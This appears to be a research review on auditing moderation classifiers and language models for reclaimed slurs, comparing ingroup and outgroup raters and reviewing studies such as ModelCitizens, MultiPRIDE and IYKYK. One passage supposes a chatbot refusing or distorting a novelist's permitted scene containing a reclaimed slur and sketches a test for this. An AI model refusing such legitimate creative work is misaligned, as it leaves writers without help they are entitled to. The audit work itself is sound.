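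ShieldGemma takes a written policy and estimates the probability that a text violates it. Its standard hate speech policy lists racial slurs as an example of a violation. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy, and its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit.

The gain came mostly from a general drop in scores. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word scores fell further for derogatory uses. If ShieldGemma gave a post 0.58 under the old policy, a drop of 0.13 would take it to 0.45, below the cut-off of 0.5, and it would no longer be flagged, whether it was friendly or hostile. Since the original system flagged too many reclaimed posts, and most posts in the collection were reclaimed, lower scores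 were bound to improve the result, but they also let more abuse through.

Raising the cut-off might have produced a similar improvement without new wording. To find out whether the definition itself helped, a developer should compare the two changes on the same posts.

The models' explanations can also give a false impression of progress. After receiving the definitions, the models filled their explanations with words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and used them to justify both kinds of answer. Their earlier, more specific observations, such as that the b-word was "playful" or that a writer used it "affectionately", largely disappeared. Reviewers might easily mistake an explanation that repeats their policy for proof that the model applied it.

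Definitions had mixed effects on the harder task of naming the context. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 40% and Gemma 2's from 25% to 41%, but Gemma 2's accuracy on the b-word fell from 41% to 23%. WildLlama's overall accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, below the 12.5% expected from random guessing among eight contexts, because the model assigned almost everything to three of them.

Chance and Chang tested only one set of definitions. They did not try giving the models examples chosen by the community, which may work better.

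### Telling a model who is speaking

Earlier work suggests that examples do help, at least with older models. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a collection called QueerReclaimLex from tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They replaced the slur in each of 109 tweets with a blank, then filled each blank with eight different words in turn, including "queer", the f-word and the t-word.

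Six gender-queer raters, two per text, judged whether each text would be harmful if written by an ingroup member and if written by an outsider. They called 15.5% of the texts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. A system with no information about who wrote a text cannot match both sets of judgements.

The researchers tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. They gave the language models a plain request, then a request that stated whether the writer was an ingroup member, then that same request with four worked examples. On texts by ingroup writers, only 18% of GPT-3.5's flags were correct with the plain request, and 31% with the examples. Llama 2's share rose from 19% to 40%. Mistral's flags also became more accurate, but it missed far more of the harmful texts.

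Models did especially badly when the text made the writer's group membership clear, for instance with the phrase "some of us". On 464 such texts, no model scored an F1 above 0.24. With the plain request, about 19 in 20 of GPT-3.5's flags were wrong. These F1 scores measure how well a model finds harmful texts, so they cannot be compared with Chance and Chang's, which measure how well it finds reclaimed ones. The scores are also low partly because so few of the texts were harmful. The published recall figures imply that the raters considered only about 15 of the 464 harmful.

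Dorn and colleagues used templates so that they could change the slur and keep the rest of the sentence the same. The choice of slur explained at most 5% of the variation in the raters' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores under the plain request. Its influence on the models' scores shrank as the prompts supplied more context. The drawback of templates is that many of the resulting sentences are ones nobody wrote. The researchers also selected tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, so the error rates are probably higher than on ordinary posts.

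A platform rarely has reliable information about who wrote a post, and the nearest substitute is the author's profile. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 contest in which 19 teams tried to detect reclaimed LGBTQ slurs, tested whether profiles help. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026, *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*) assembled 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English for the contest. They recruited 165 native speakers to rate the posts, five per post, and tried to balance the raters by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ.

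Teams working in Italian and Spanish could run their systems with and without the authors' profiles. More than half of the systems did worse with the profiles, and the largest gain in F1 was about 0.03. One team blamed uninformative profiles that contained only a phrase such as "Music lover" or the name of a city.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, used a language model to guess from each tweet and profile whether the writer was affiliated with the LGBTQ community. They trained a second model on those guesses and combined it with a slur classifier. The combination scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, against 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system, and neither difference was statistically significant. They acknowledge that profiling users raises problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. A platform that guessed people's sexuality this way would take on those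 risks with no measurable benefit to the people it profiled.

### What a high score can hide

The MultiPRIDE organisers ranked systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all others. The best systems scored 0.90 in Italian, 0.78 in Spanish and 0.64 in English. Raters also agreed most in Italian (alpha 0.60), followed by Spanish (0.30) and English (0.16).

The Italian result is less impressive than it looks, because a system could score well by learning which words were usually friendly. The organisers counted the word "trans" in 5 reclaimed posts and 451 others, while a playful respelling of an Italian anti-gay slur appeared only in reclaimed posts. Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza (2026), in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE*, came second in Italian, also with 0.90, using a simple classifier that weighed words and short strings of letters. This classifier would probably fail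 if hostile users adopted the friendly spelling. The organisers had also searched for posts containing positive words such as "pride" and "rainbow", which may have given systems another shortcut.

Only 147 of the 1,711 English posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled no posts as reclaimed would be right 91% of the time. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara, 2026) reports that its system had an F1 of 0.31 on reclaimed posts and 0.93 on the others. The published rates imply that the system found 19 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test and wrongly labeled 45 others as reclaimed. The system came fifth of 18 entries.

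Some of the English labels also look doubtful. In one post marked as reclaimed, the writer says they use the t-word only when working on cars. Under Kurrek and colleagues' scheme, this use would be a homonym. An auditor who finds labels like this should check them with community members before counting mismatches as model errors.

The contest also included a few general language models. Crescenzi and colleagues prompted two small Qwen models without training them on the task, and they scored 0.17 and 0.43 on a set of practice posts. The smaller one labeled 216 of 218 posts as reclaimed. The winning English system used the much more capable Claude 4.5 Haiku with a list of reclaimed terms, and scored 0.64.

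Claude 4.5 Haiku is the newest general-purpose model in any of these audits. Chance and Chang tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. There appears to be no published audit of how these leading models handle reclaimed slurs. They may do considerably better, particularly at using details in a long conversation, but the low agreement among raters limits how high any system can score. The older results are a reason to test a current model, though they are a poor guide to how it will perform.

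### Tests of what a model writes

All of these audits test how a system judges text that someone else wrote. A chatbot may pass by correctly recognising Al's remark as friendly, yet still fail a novelist who asks it to write the scene with Al, Bob and the f-word. It could refuse, or it could make Al sound contemptuous.

Studies of what models write are scarce, and the closest ones concern slang or dialect more than slurs. In *Guardrails, not Guidance*, Tint (2025) gave seven models 500 pairs of questions from Quora. He measured how close each question was to a set of 57 queer slang terms, then used a classifier to detect emotions in the replies. In all seven models, questions closer to queer slang got replies with more negative emotion and less positive emotion. Disapproval was among the emotions most strongly associated with the slang.

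This is weak evidence of bias against queer users. Tint measured similarity to slang, so a question could score as close to slang without containing any. He did not restrict the pairs to questions with the same meaning, so a sad or controversial topic could account for a negative reply. He also did not compare queer slang with other slang, and he notes that the models may simply respond differently to informal language. The models he tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also old.

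*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) examines text that models wrote in African American English. The models used the dialect's grammatical features less than human speakers do, and they reproduced stereotypes about Black people's upbringing in very positive language. A toxicity score would probably miss the stereotypes, because the text is cheerful and doesn't look abusive. Speakers of the dialect would be better able to notice them.

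An audit of writing about slurs could follow the six steps above, using requests instead of posts. For the novelist's scene, an auditor might send the same request twenty times and count how often the model refuses, masks the word, substitutes a milder one or writes it in full. Gay readers could then judge whether the completed scenes sound affectionate or contemptuous. The auditor could also send a matching set of requests for real abuse, to check whether a change that helped the novelist had made the model easier to misuse. Running both sets with the output filter on and then off would show whether the filter or another part of the system was responsible for the results.

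### The end of Perspective

Researchers will soon be unable to repeat many earlier audits because those audits relied on Perspective API, which Google is closing. In its closure notice, Google says that AI has advanced and that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It will not give users direct help moving to another service and names no successor, mentioning only "various tools" that Perspective inspired. It stopped considering requests for higher usage limits after February 2026.

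Some Perspective users are moving to general language models. On Discourse's support forum, for example, someone who asked whether to switch to them was told to use the software's AI features instead of the Perspective plugin. Chance and Chang chose their four moderation models partly because developers increasingly present such models as Perspective's successors. Most of the systems they tested did better than Perspective on reclaimed slurs, but none agreed with the raters closely enough to be a dependable replacement.

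Perspective's closure on December 31, 2026 will also disrupt before-and-after comparisons. Researchers who scored a system with Perspective before a change will need another classifier to score later versions, and a 0.8 from that classifier may not mean the same thing. Until the closure, they can run Perspective and its replacement on the same labelled posts and record how the two differ. After that, they will be able to reuse only the posts and the community's labels from the old audit.

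## Choosing raters from inside and outside the targeted group

An audit compares a system's output with human labels, so its result depends on who supplied the labels. A developer can hire a general crowd, recruit members of the targeted group, consult activists and professionals who deal with abuse, or work through an organisation that represents the group.

### Crowds, activists, group members and organisations

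A general crowd is quick and cheap to hire, but for any one slur, most of its members are outgroup raters (people who do not belong to the group a text is about), and they can outvote the people the word targets. They may also see hate where better-informed people do not. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racist activists label 6,909 tweets, then gave the same tweets to unselected workers on CrowdFlower, a site for small paid tasks. The activists labeled 15% of the tweets racist, sexist or both, compared with 26% by the crowd's majority vote. Agreement between the activists and the majority vote, measured by kappa, was 0.34 overall and 0.70 on tweets where the crowd workers all agreed. Waseem therefore suggested that activists concentrate on the tweets that crowd workers disagree about.

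Waseem's shortcut would save the activists time, but a unanimous crowd can still disagree with the targeted group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) introduced "specialised rater pools", panels formed by how raters describe their own identity. One comment in its dataset sarcastically predicted that people would call a white gunman mentally ill, not a terrorist. All five outgroup raters found it toxic, but none of the five African American raters did. This was among the paper's most extreme cases, and no activist would have seen the comment under Waseem's shortcut because the outgroup raters all agreed.

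Raters from the targeted group know how its members talk to each other and what it is like to be the target of a slur. They also disagree among themselves, and some share other people's prejudices about their group.

Activists and professionals such as moderators are more likely to recognise coded abuse, and many have already thought about what should count as abuse. But they are scarce, and their views may differ from those of other people in the group. Experts can also be biased. Goyal and colleagues cite a classifier trained on expert labels that flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist at nearly twice the rate of tweets in White-aligned English.

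Some projects recruit people who are both activists and members of a targeted group. *The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of online abuse in Hindi, Tamil and English, began with twenty raters, sixteen of whom stayed to the end. Most of the original twenty did research or activism on gender and sexuality in India. All identified as LGBTQIA+, and at least a third identified as Muslim or as Dalit, a group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

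A civil society organisation can reach people who would not answer a stranger's advertisement. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) worked with such organisations in Jordan, Francophone West Africa and Kenya to collect 3,022 posts for *ALTO*, a study of online violence against women. The organisations chose search terms, ran tip lines where people could report abuse, and supplied the raters, who were all women and native speakers. Each language had two raters and an expert who settled disagreements.

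The raters also changed the guidelines, which originally did not say how to treat a slur for women aimed at a man. After discussing such posts, the group decided that they usually did not count as violence against women, but made an exception for slurs so extreme that women reading them would probably be distressed. The raters then relabelled the earlier posts. A crowd worker who sees a few posts and never meets the researchers has little chance to fix a rule like this.

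The weakness of this approach is that the organisation decides who is heard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their panels of women left out other people who face the same abuse, including some LGBTQ people. An organisation might also give its own official position without asking its members. In *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, McCullough and Villeneuve (2025) treat hearing from a community through third parties as the minimum and involving its members directly as better practice.

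### ModelCitizens: the same posts, rated from both sides

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison of ingroup and outgroup raters. It covers eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The study started with 2,520 statements from Toxigen, an existing collection of machine-written text about minorities. GPT-4o then wrote two Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one harmless. Ingroup raters removed the unrealistic conversations, which left 4,302 versions with conversation. Together with the original statements, these made 6,822 posts.

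The researchers recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that finds participants for studies. Three ingroup and three outgroup raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the targeted group, which produced about 40,000 labels. Scores above 3 counted as toxic. Outgroup raters were therefore predicting other people's reactions rather than reporting their own.

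The ingroup and outgroup disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it *missed harm* when only the ingroup finds a post toxic, and *amplified harm* when only the outgroup does. The table gives each as a percentage of posts.

| Group the post is about | Missed harm, statement alone | Amplified harm, statement alone | Missed harm, with conversation | Amplified harm, with conversation |
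|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 19.6 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 9.8 |
| Black people | 6.1 | 28.3 | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Jewish people | 8.7 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| Latino people | 15.2 | 14.2 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 13.4 | 21.7 | 10.5 | 29.6 |
| Mexican people | 8.9 | 10.1 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
| Muslims | 9.3 | 12.3 | 21.2 | 9.9 |
| Women | 4.0 | 13.1 | 10.6 | 15.9 |
| Average | 10.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 14.9 |

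When raters saw only the statement, outsiders tended to overestimate the harm in posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and to underestimate it in posts about Asian people. A classifier trained on outsiders' labels would therefore tend to block too many posts about the first three groups and too few about Asian people. Raising or lowering its cut-off for all posts could not correct both errors.

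Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans overestimate harm against some of these groups because they have become especially alert to it. They do not explain why Asian people are the exception, but one of their examples points to a possible reason. Asian raters found a statement about wanting "to keep them from coming here in the first place" toxic, but outsiders did not. The statement names no group, so outsiders may not have connected it with hostility towards Asian people. Missed harm fell from 19.6% to 8.2% once raters could see a conversation, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

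### What the added conversation changed

Conversation did not reliably reduce disagreement between raters inside and outside the targeted group. Total disagreement fell from 25.0% to 18.0% for posts about Asian people and from 34.4% to 30.4% for posts about Black people, but it rose for most other groups, including from 21.6% to 31.1% for Muslims. For posts about Black people, outsiders also raised fewer false alarms but missed more of what Black raters found harmful, which changed the main type of error.

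Seeing a post within a conversation also changed how raters labeled it. Labels for posts about Muslims, women and Black people tended to change from harmless to toxic, while labels for posts about the other groups more often changed from toxic to harmless. In one harmless conversation, someone asks whether all Asians love kung fu movies, and another person repeats the stereotype. The Asian raters did not find the repeated statement toxic in that setting, but the raters from outside the group did.

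These averages are hard to interpret because they combine hostile and harmless conversations. A hostile conversation should make a statement look worse and a harmless one should make it look better, so the average partly depends on how many of each passed the quality check. Separate results would show whether outsiders have more trouble recognising hidden hostility or harmless conversations.

Some of the 27.5% disagreement would also occur between two panels from the same group. Suppose each member of a group has a 70% chance of calling a post toxic. A panel of three would call it toxic by majority vote 78% of the time, and two such panels would disagree 2 × 0.78 × 0.22 = 34% of the time. Chance doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because Suvarna and colleagues found statistically significant differences between ingroup and outgroup ratings, though weaker ones for posts about Latino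 and Mexican people. A developer repeating the study should add a second ingroup panel to measure how much disagreement remains after accounting for chance.

### Classifiers trained on the ingroup's labels

Suvarna and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 6,153 of the posts to create LlamaCitizen-8B and GemmaCitizen-12B. They tested these and ten other systems on the remaining 669 posts, counting the ingroup's label as correct. The table shows the main results, with F1 calculated for toxic posts.

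| System | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaCitizen-8B | 75.2% | 0.72 |
| GemmaCitizen-12B | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 69.7% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 69.2% | 0.70 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | 68.7% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 64.3% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 63.6% | 0.32 |
| Perspective | 58.6% | 0.21 |

About 40% of the whole collection is toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would be right about 60% of the time. OpenAI's moderation tool was only slightly more accurate than that, and Perspective was less accurate. Both had low F1 scores because they missed most of the toxic posts.

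LlamaCitizen-8B was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than o4-mini, but their F1 scores were almost equal. If 40% of the test posts were toxic, the published scores imply that o4-mini caught about 94% of them and wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless posts, while LlamaCitizen-8B caught about 79% and wrongly flagged about 27%. On these estimates, the fine-tuned model blocked less harmless text but let more harmful text through, and a community would have to decide whether it wanted that trade-off. Like the earlier audits, this comparison includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

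The researchers also trained the same Llama model on different raters' labels to test how much the choice of raters mattered. Accuracy was 72.3% with outgroup labels, 74.9% with merged labels from both sides and 75.2% with ingroup labels. Most of the improvement over the original 64.3% therefore came from training on the collection, regardless of who had labelled it. Ingroup labels added 2.9 points over outgroup labels, but their advantage over merged labels was only about two posts in 669. The test also favours ingroup training, because it counts the ingroup's answers as correct.

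This is a fair choice if the purpose is to predict what members of a group find harmful, but it means the result cannot be used as independent evidence that their judgement is better. The reason for giving their labels more weight has to be that they are the people the words target.

ModelCitizens is also limited because a model wrote all of its statements and conversations. These describe groups from outside more than they show how members talk to each other, so the results offer little evidence about reclaimed slurs. The study covers only English text and raters who lived in the United States. Some panels were also unbalanced, with men making up 90% of the Jewish raters and Christians making up 97% of the Black raters.

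Recruiting raters carefully does not guarantee an accurate classifier. After training on the labels from Jordan, West Africa and Kenya, Zhang and colleagues' multilingual model found 87.5% of the abusive French posts, but it also flagged 79% of the harmless French posts that referred to gender. In one flagged post, the writer complained that a man had taken her for a "go facile", African French slang for a promiscuous woman. Zhang and colleagues consider the term reclaimed in this use.

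### How much a rater's identity explains

Studies of raters in general find that identity explains little about any one person's answers. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of offensiveness ratings and found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people rating the same text. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two raters from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

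They describe a person's judgement as the sum of three parts:

judgement = average view of the text + shift associated with the rater's background + individual remainder

If the individual remainders are independent and have the same variance, σ², their average across *n* raters has variance σ²/*n*. Averaging does not reduce the shift that members of a group share. A panel of three, as in ModelCitizens, leaves a third of the individual variance in the average, and a panel of thirty leaves a thirtieth. With too few raters, a developer can therefore miss small but real differences between groups.

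Other evidence is mixed. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that no rater characteristic on its own had a reliable effect in two collections, and that features of the text, such as ethnic slurs, mattered more. But in one of the collections, a combination of age and political ideology had a strong effect. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined texts that split raters into opposing camps. It found that ethnicity helped explain the split in all but one of the collections it tested, and that African American raters stood out.

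The results may differ partly because many texts in a general collection have nothing to do with the rater's own group. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of comments with strong disagreement between ingroup and outgroup panels mentioned an identity, compared with about half of comments with full agreement. A developer with a small budget could therefore use a general crowd to rate ordinary rudeness and save ingroup raters for text about their group, including all text with slurs against it.

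The choice of raters depends on the question they are asked as well as on the text. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), ingroup raters of African American English agreed more closely about which tweets were angry (kappa 0.71) than outgroup raters did (0.50). The study concerns emotion, not offence, but it suggests that knowing a dialect helps people recognise a writer's tone. Outsiders can still give useful answers. For example, if the novel containing the scene with Al and Bob is for a general audience, straight readers could report whether they understood Al's remark as a joke.

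Group membership is a reason to invite someone to rate content, but it can't replace their own judgment. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns against predicting one person's labels from a group's average. Chance and colleagues similarly object that a simple split between ingroup and outgroup hides the differences within each.

### People in several groups, and groups with few members

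A Black gay man may be the target of the n-word, the f-slur and insults that combine the two. Goyal and colleagues needed separate panels for their statistics, so they put each person in only one panel and limited how many members could belong to both groups. At most 20.1% of the LGBTQ panel could also be African American, and at most 6.75% of the African American panel could also be LGBTQ. Each cap was one and a half times the group's share of the US population. This made the panels easier to compare but left few people who could speak as members of both groups. A developer seeking advice on a word used mainly against Black gay men should recruit them specifically.

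Screening can also remove the opinions a developer is looking for. Raters in Goyal and colleagues' study had to score at least 75% on a test of 50 questions with set answers. The researchers kept ambiguous examples about African American and LGBTQ people out of the test, so that nobody would fail because of their views on the study's subject or learn a "correct" answer to it. Tests for raters of reclaimed slurs need the same care, because a test that counted every use of the n-word as toxic would exclude many of the people best able to recognise a friendly use.

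Small groups are hard to recruit through commercial sites. Suvarna and colleagues chose eight of the 13 groups in Toxigen partly because Prolific had enough members of each. The groups they left out may face just as much abuse. It is also easier to work out who said what in a small panel, since someone's age, town and religion may be enough to identify them. Waseem treated all the activists as a single rater to protect their privacy, which made it impossible to study how they disagreed.

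A developer who cannot find enough raters might simulate them with a language model. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) gave language models ingroup and outgroup personas and had them label hate speech. This is fast and exposes nobody's identity, but the answers may not resemble the group's. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. When told to answer as a member of a group, the models tended to give answers closer to what outsiders thought of the group than to what members thought of themselves. One likely reason is that text mentioning an identity may come from insiders or outsiders, and models learn from both. Newer models may do better, but checking would still require real members of the group.

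### Protecting people who disclose their identity

Recruiting raters by identity creates a record that could harm the people in it. Partnership on AI's *AI Bias Is Putting LGBTQIA+ People at Risk* (2026) notes that some governments use surveillance technology to find LGBTQ people in countries where same-sex relationships are a crime. A leaked list of Dalit raters could likewise expose them to discrimination by employers or neighbours. People may also withdraw if they lose trust. After the dating app Grindr shared users' HIV status with analytics companies, far fewer users disclosed their status.

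Even with names deleted, a published file that marks someone as an ingroup rater for the f-slur reveals their sexuality to anyone who can work out who they are. Their ratings may also show which insults hurt them most.

McCullough and Villeneuve's guidelines, which they wrote for Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, offer several safeguards that a slur project can adopt:

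- *Let people describe themselves.* Guessing identity from a name, a photo or online behaviour takes away their choice and can put them in the wrong category. Self-description takes longer and usually produces a smaller dataset.
- *Collect as little as possible.* A project about caste slurs may need to know a rater's caste but probably has no need to know their sexuality. It should delete the information as soon as it can.
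- *Ask for consent to a specific use, for a limited time.* People should have to opt in, and a company should not reuse their answers for something else, such as advertising.
- *Agree in advance on what counts as harm.* Otherwise a company may carefully protect the data and then use it to measure something the community does not care about.

Another safeguard is to keep raters' identities separate from their ratings. Goyal and colleagues had an outside company recruit the raters and keep their personal details, while the researchers received ratings under pseudonyms. The company told raters that their identity had determined which panel they joined. A community organisation could do this instead, and raters might trust it more, but it would need the money and skills to keep the records secure.

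McCullough and Villeneuve wrote the guidelines for checking whether a system with one fixed task treats groups fairly, and say the guidelines suit such systems better than models that developers keep retraining. This limit matters most when a rater withdraws consent. A developer can delete the rater's details and labels from a dataset, but cannot easily remove the influence of that data from a model already trained on it. The developer should explain this before the rater agrees to take part.

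## What to do when members of a community disagree

After raters from the targeted group judge a text, a developer has to combine their answers into one decision. When the raters disagree, the method of combining answers determines whose view prevails. People targeted by the same slur often disagree about it, even when they have a lot else in common.

### The IYKYK study

Chance and colleagues examined this kind of disagreement in the IYKYK study, published in April 2026. They recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in artificial intelligence. Fifty-four people filled in a screening form and chose to rate the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. The researchers hoped for 15 raters per word but received 21 completed tasks in total. Each rater judged 100 posts for a $45 gift card, and seven also gave interviews.

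The researchers picked posts that the classifier Detoxify had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic, so the mix of posts does not reflect everyday use. They gave raters definitions but no training, and asked them to answer from their own experience, not as representatives of a community.

The table lists the seven questions and the alpha for each.

| Question | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
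| If the author is ingroup, is this pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Making no assumption about the author, is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Whom is the slur directed at? | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| What is the main context, such as quotation or sarcasm? | 0.13 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Is there a second context? (optional) | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.01 |
| If the author is ingroup, should a moderation model report the post as hate speech? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
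| If the author is outgroup, should it report the post? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

The overall alphas given earlier (0.15, 0.06 and 0.21) appear to be averages of these seven figures. Leaving out the optional question would raise them by only 0.02 or 0.03.

Raters agreed most on whether a use was derogatory. Reclamation was much harder to judge. Even when the researchers merged the two kinds of reclamation into a single "reclaimed" label, all the raters agreed on only 11 to 13% of posts.

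### Which posts the raters would report

For all three slurs, raters wanted more posts reported if the author was an outsider. The table shows the share of answers in favour of reporting. It also shows the average gap between Perspective's score for attacks on identity and the share of raters who would report the post.

| Slur | Would report, ingroup author | Would report, outgroup author | Gap from Perspective, ingroup author | Gap from Perspective, outgroup author |
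|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word were much closer to the raters' views of outsiders' posts than to their views of posts by Black authors. It scored none of these posts below 0.40. It also missed other meanings of slurs. For a post about smoking that used the British word for cigarettes, its score was 0.70 higher than the share of raters who would report the post. This comparison assumes that a score of 0.7 means seven in ten raters would object, which is only roughly what the score is meant to measure.

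To find what predicted a decision to report, the researchers trained a set of decision trees on the answers. The trees most often used the post author's assumed group, followed by whether the rater considered the use derogatory and whether the author had aimed the slur at themselves. The setup favored the author's group in this ranking because the researchers entered each post twice and changed only that feature. The ranking also reflects how often the trees used a feature, not how much the feature changed the answer.

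A separate analysis examined when raters changed their answer depending on the author's group. For the f-word, they were 42 percentage points more likely to do so if they saw pride reclamation than if they saw no reclamation. For the n-word, they were 56 points more likely to do so for quotations than for posts discussing identity. A rule that lets anyone quote a slur might therefore suit one word and not another. These results are tentative, since Chance and colleagues mark several of them as statistically significant but also say that, with so little data, the results are not significant.

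### What the interviews added

The interviews suggest why members of the same group might answer differently from one another. One transgender participant did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as a word for cisgender gay men. Another found the English word more "chic" than slurs in their native language, and linked the difference to class and caste. Both people interviewed about the b-word had mostly heard it as misogynistic abuse growing up, and came across reclaimed uses later, at college or online. A participant who had rated the n-word distinguished the form ending in "-a", which Black people more often reclaim, from the form ending in "-er", which more strongly suggests malice.

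The participant who did not reclaim the f-word also doubted that moderators could settle such disagreements fairly, saying, "I don't know what a better world would be like." Removing a post might protect one person but harm people who use the word among themselves.

### Why agreement might be so low

Chance and colleagues conclude that community members really do disagree about how to understand reclaimed slurs, but low agreement between raters does not prove this on its own. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes between disagreement caused by raters' mistakes, unclear instructions, texts that contain too little information, and differences in values. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) notes that an alpha below about 0.33 can reflect a subjective task, poor guidelines or unsuitable raters.

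Missing context contributed to the disagreement. One tweet said that b-words "want a lemonade moment so bad". One person took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose album *Lemonade* came out in 2016, while another thought it was nonsense. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes how raters who lack context imagine it differently. Context can also change many labels. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021), crowd workers called 18% of about 8,000 tweets abusive when they saw each one alone, but 10% when they could also see the preceding tweets. These figures don't show that context would produce agreement, and in ModelCitizens it often failed to bring ingroup and outgroup raters closer together.

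Some apparent disagreements also disappear when raters can discuss them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments, raters reviewed the cases where their answers differed. They had originally given identical answers on 34 to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and marked answers that could both be right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, and in many of them raters accepted that the other reading was valid. The contexts in IYKYK probably overlapped in a similar way, since a post can be both sarcastic and about identity.

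Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. Dorn and colleagues recruited their six raters through Queer in AI, one of the networks that IYKYK used, yet found kappas of 0.80 for texts by ingroup authors and 0.60 for texts by outsiders. They had given the raters a definition of harm in which most criteria, such as using a slur pejoratively or attacking a minority, applied only to outgroup authors. A text by an ingroup author counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The raters may have agreed largely because this definition left them less to decide. The researchers also removed 88 texts that had received opposite answers, and do not make clear whether the kappas include them. A developer can raise agreement with a tighter definition, but whoever writes it then makes many of the decisions for the raters.

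Alpha can exaggerate disagreement when one answer is much more common than the other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of texts on which raters agreed more than 85% of the time but alpha was below 0.45. It adds that in such cases, changing one label in a set of only 100 texts can shift alpha dramatically. For the n-word with an ingroup author, 24% of answers favoured reporting. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree 63.5% of the time (0.24² + 0.76²), so an alpha of 0.17 means that pairs of raters agreed on about 70% of posts.

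The same calculation does not help with outgroup authors. Raters split almost evenly on whether to report their n-word posts, and an alpha of −0.06 means that pairs of raters agreed only about 47% of the time. Raters may have applied different blanket rules. If three of six raters reported every outsider's post and the other three reported none, only 6 of the 15 possible pairs would agree, which is 40% against the 50% expected by chance and gives an alpha of −0.20. Random answers could also produce an alpha close to zero, but the interviews make a difference in norms plausible. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought that only Black people should use it, but someone can believe that and still not want a machine to report every outsider who does.

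The sample was very small, so the exact alphas could easily change with other raters, but even a few people are enough to show that a community is not unanimous. These raters all came from networks for AI researchers, so they had an unusual amount in common, although they had grown up in different countries and some spoke English as a second language. Larger studies also find low agreement within groups. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of a chatbot's answers about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Alphas for toxicity were between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group examined, including women, men, Black people and white people.

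Most likely, members' norms do differ, and missing context and broad questions exaggerate the differences. IYKYK cannot show how much each cause contributes. A developer could find out more by asking raters to judge some posts twice, showing the surrounding conversation for half of the posts, and letting raters discuss a sample of disagreements. Raters who contradict their earlier answers are probably unsure, while those who keep their answer after seeing the context and hearing the other side probably hold a different norm.

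### Ingroup labels as a gold standard

Suvarna and colleagues advocate treating ingroup labels as the gold standard for toxicity. Chance worked on both that study and IYKYK, which concludes that ingroup raters alone cannot supply one reliable set of labels. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because ingroup members may be the right people to ask even if they disagree. Keeping only one label per post hides that disagreement, since a label that two of three raters supported looks the same as a unanimous one.

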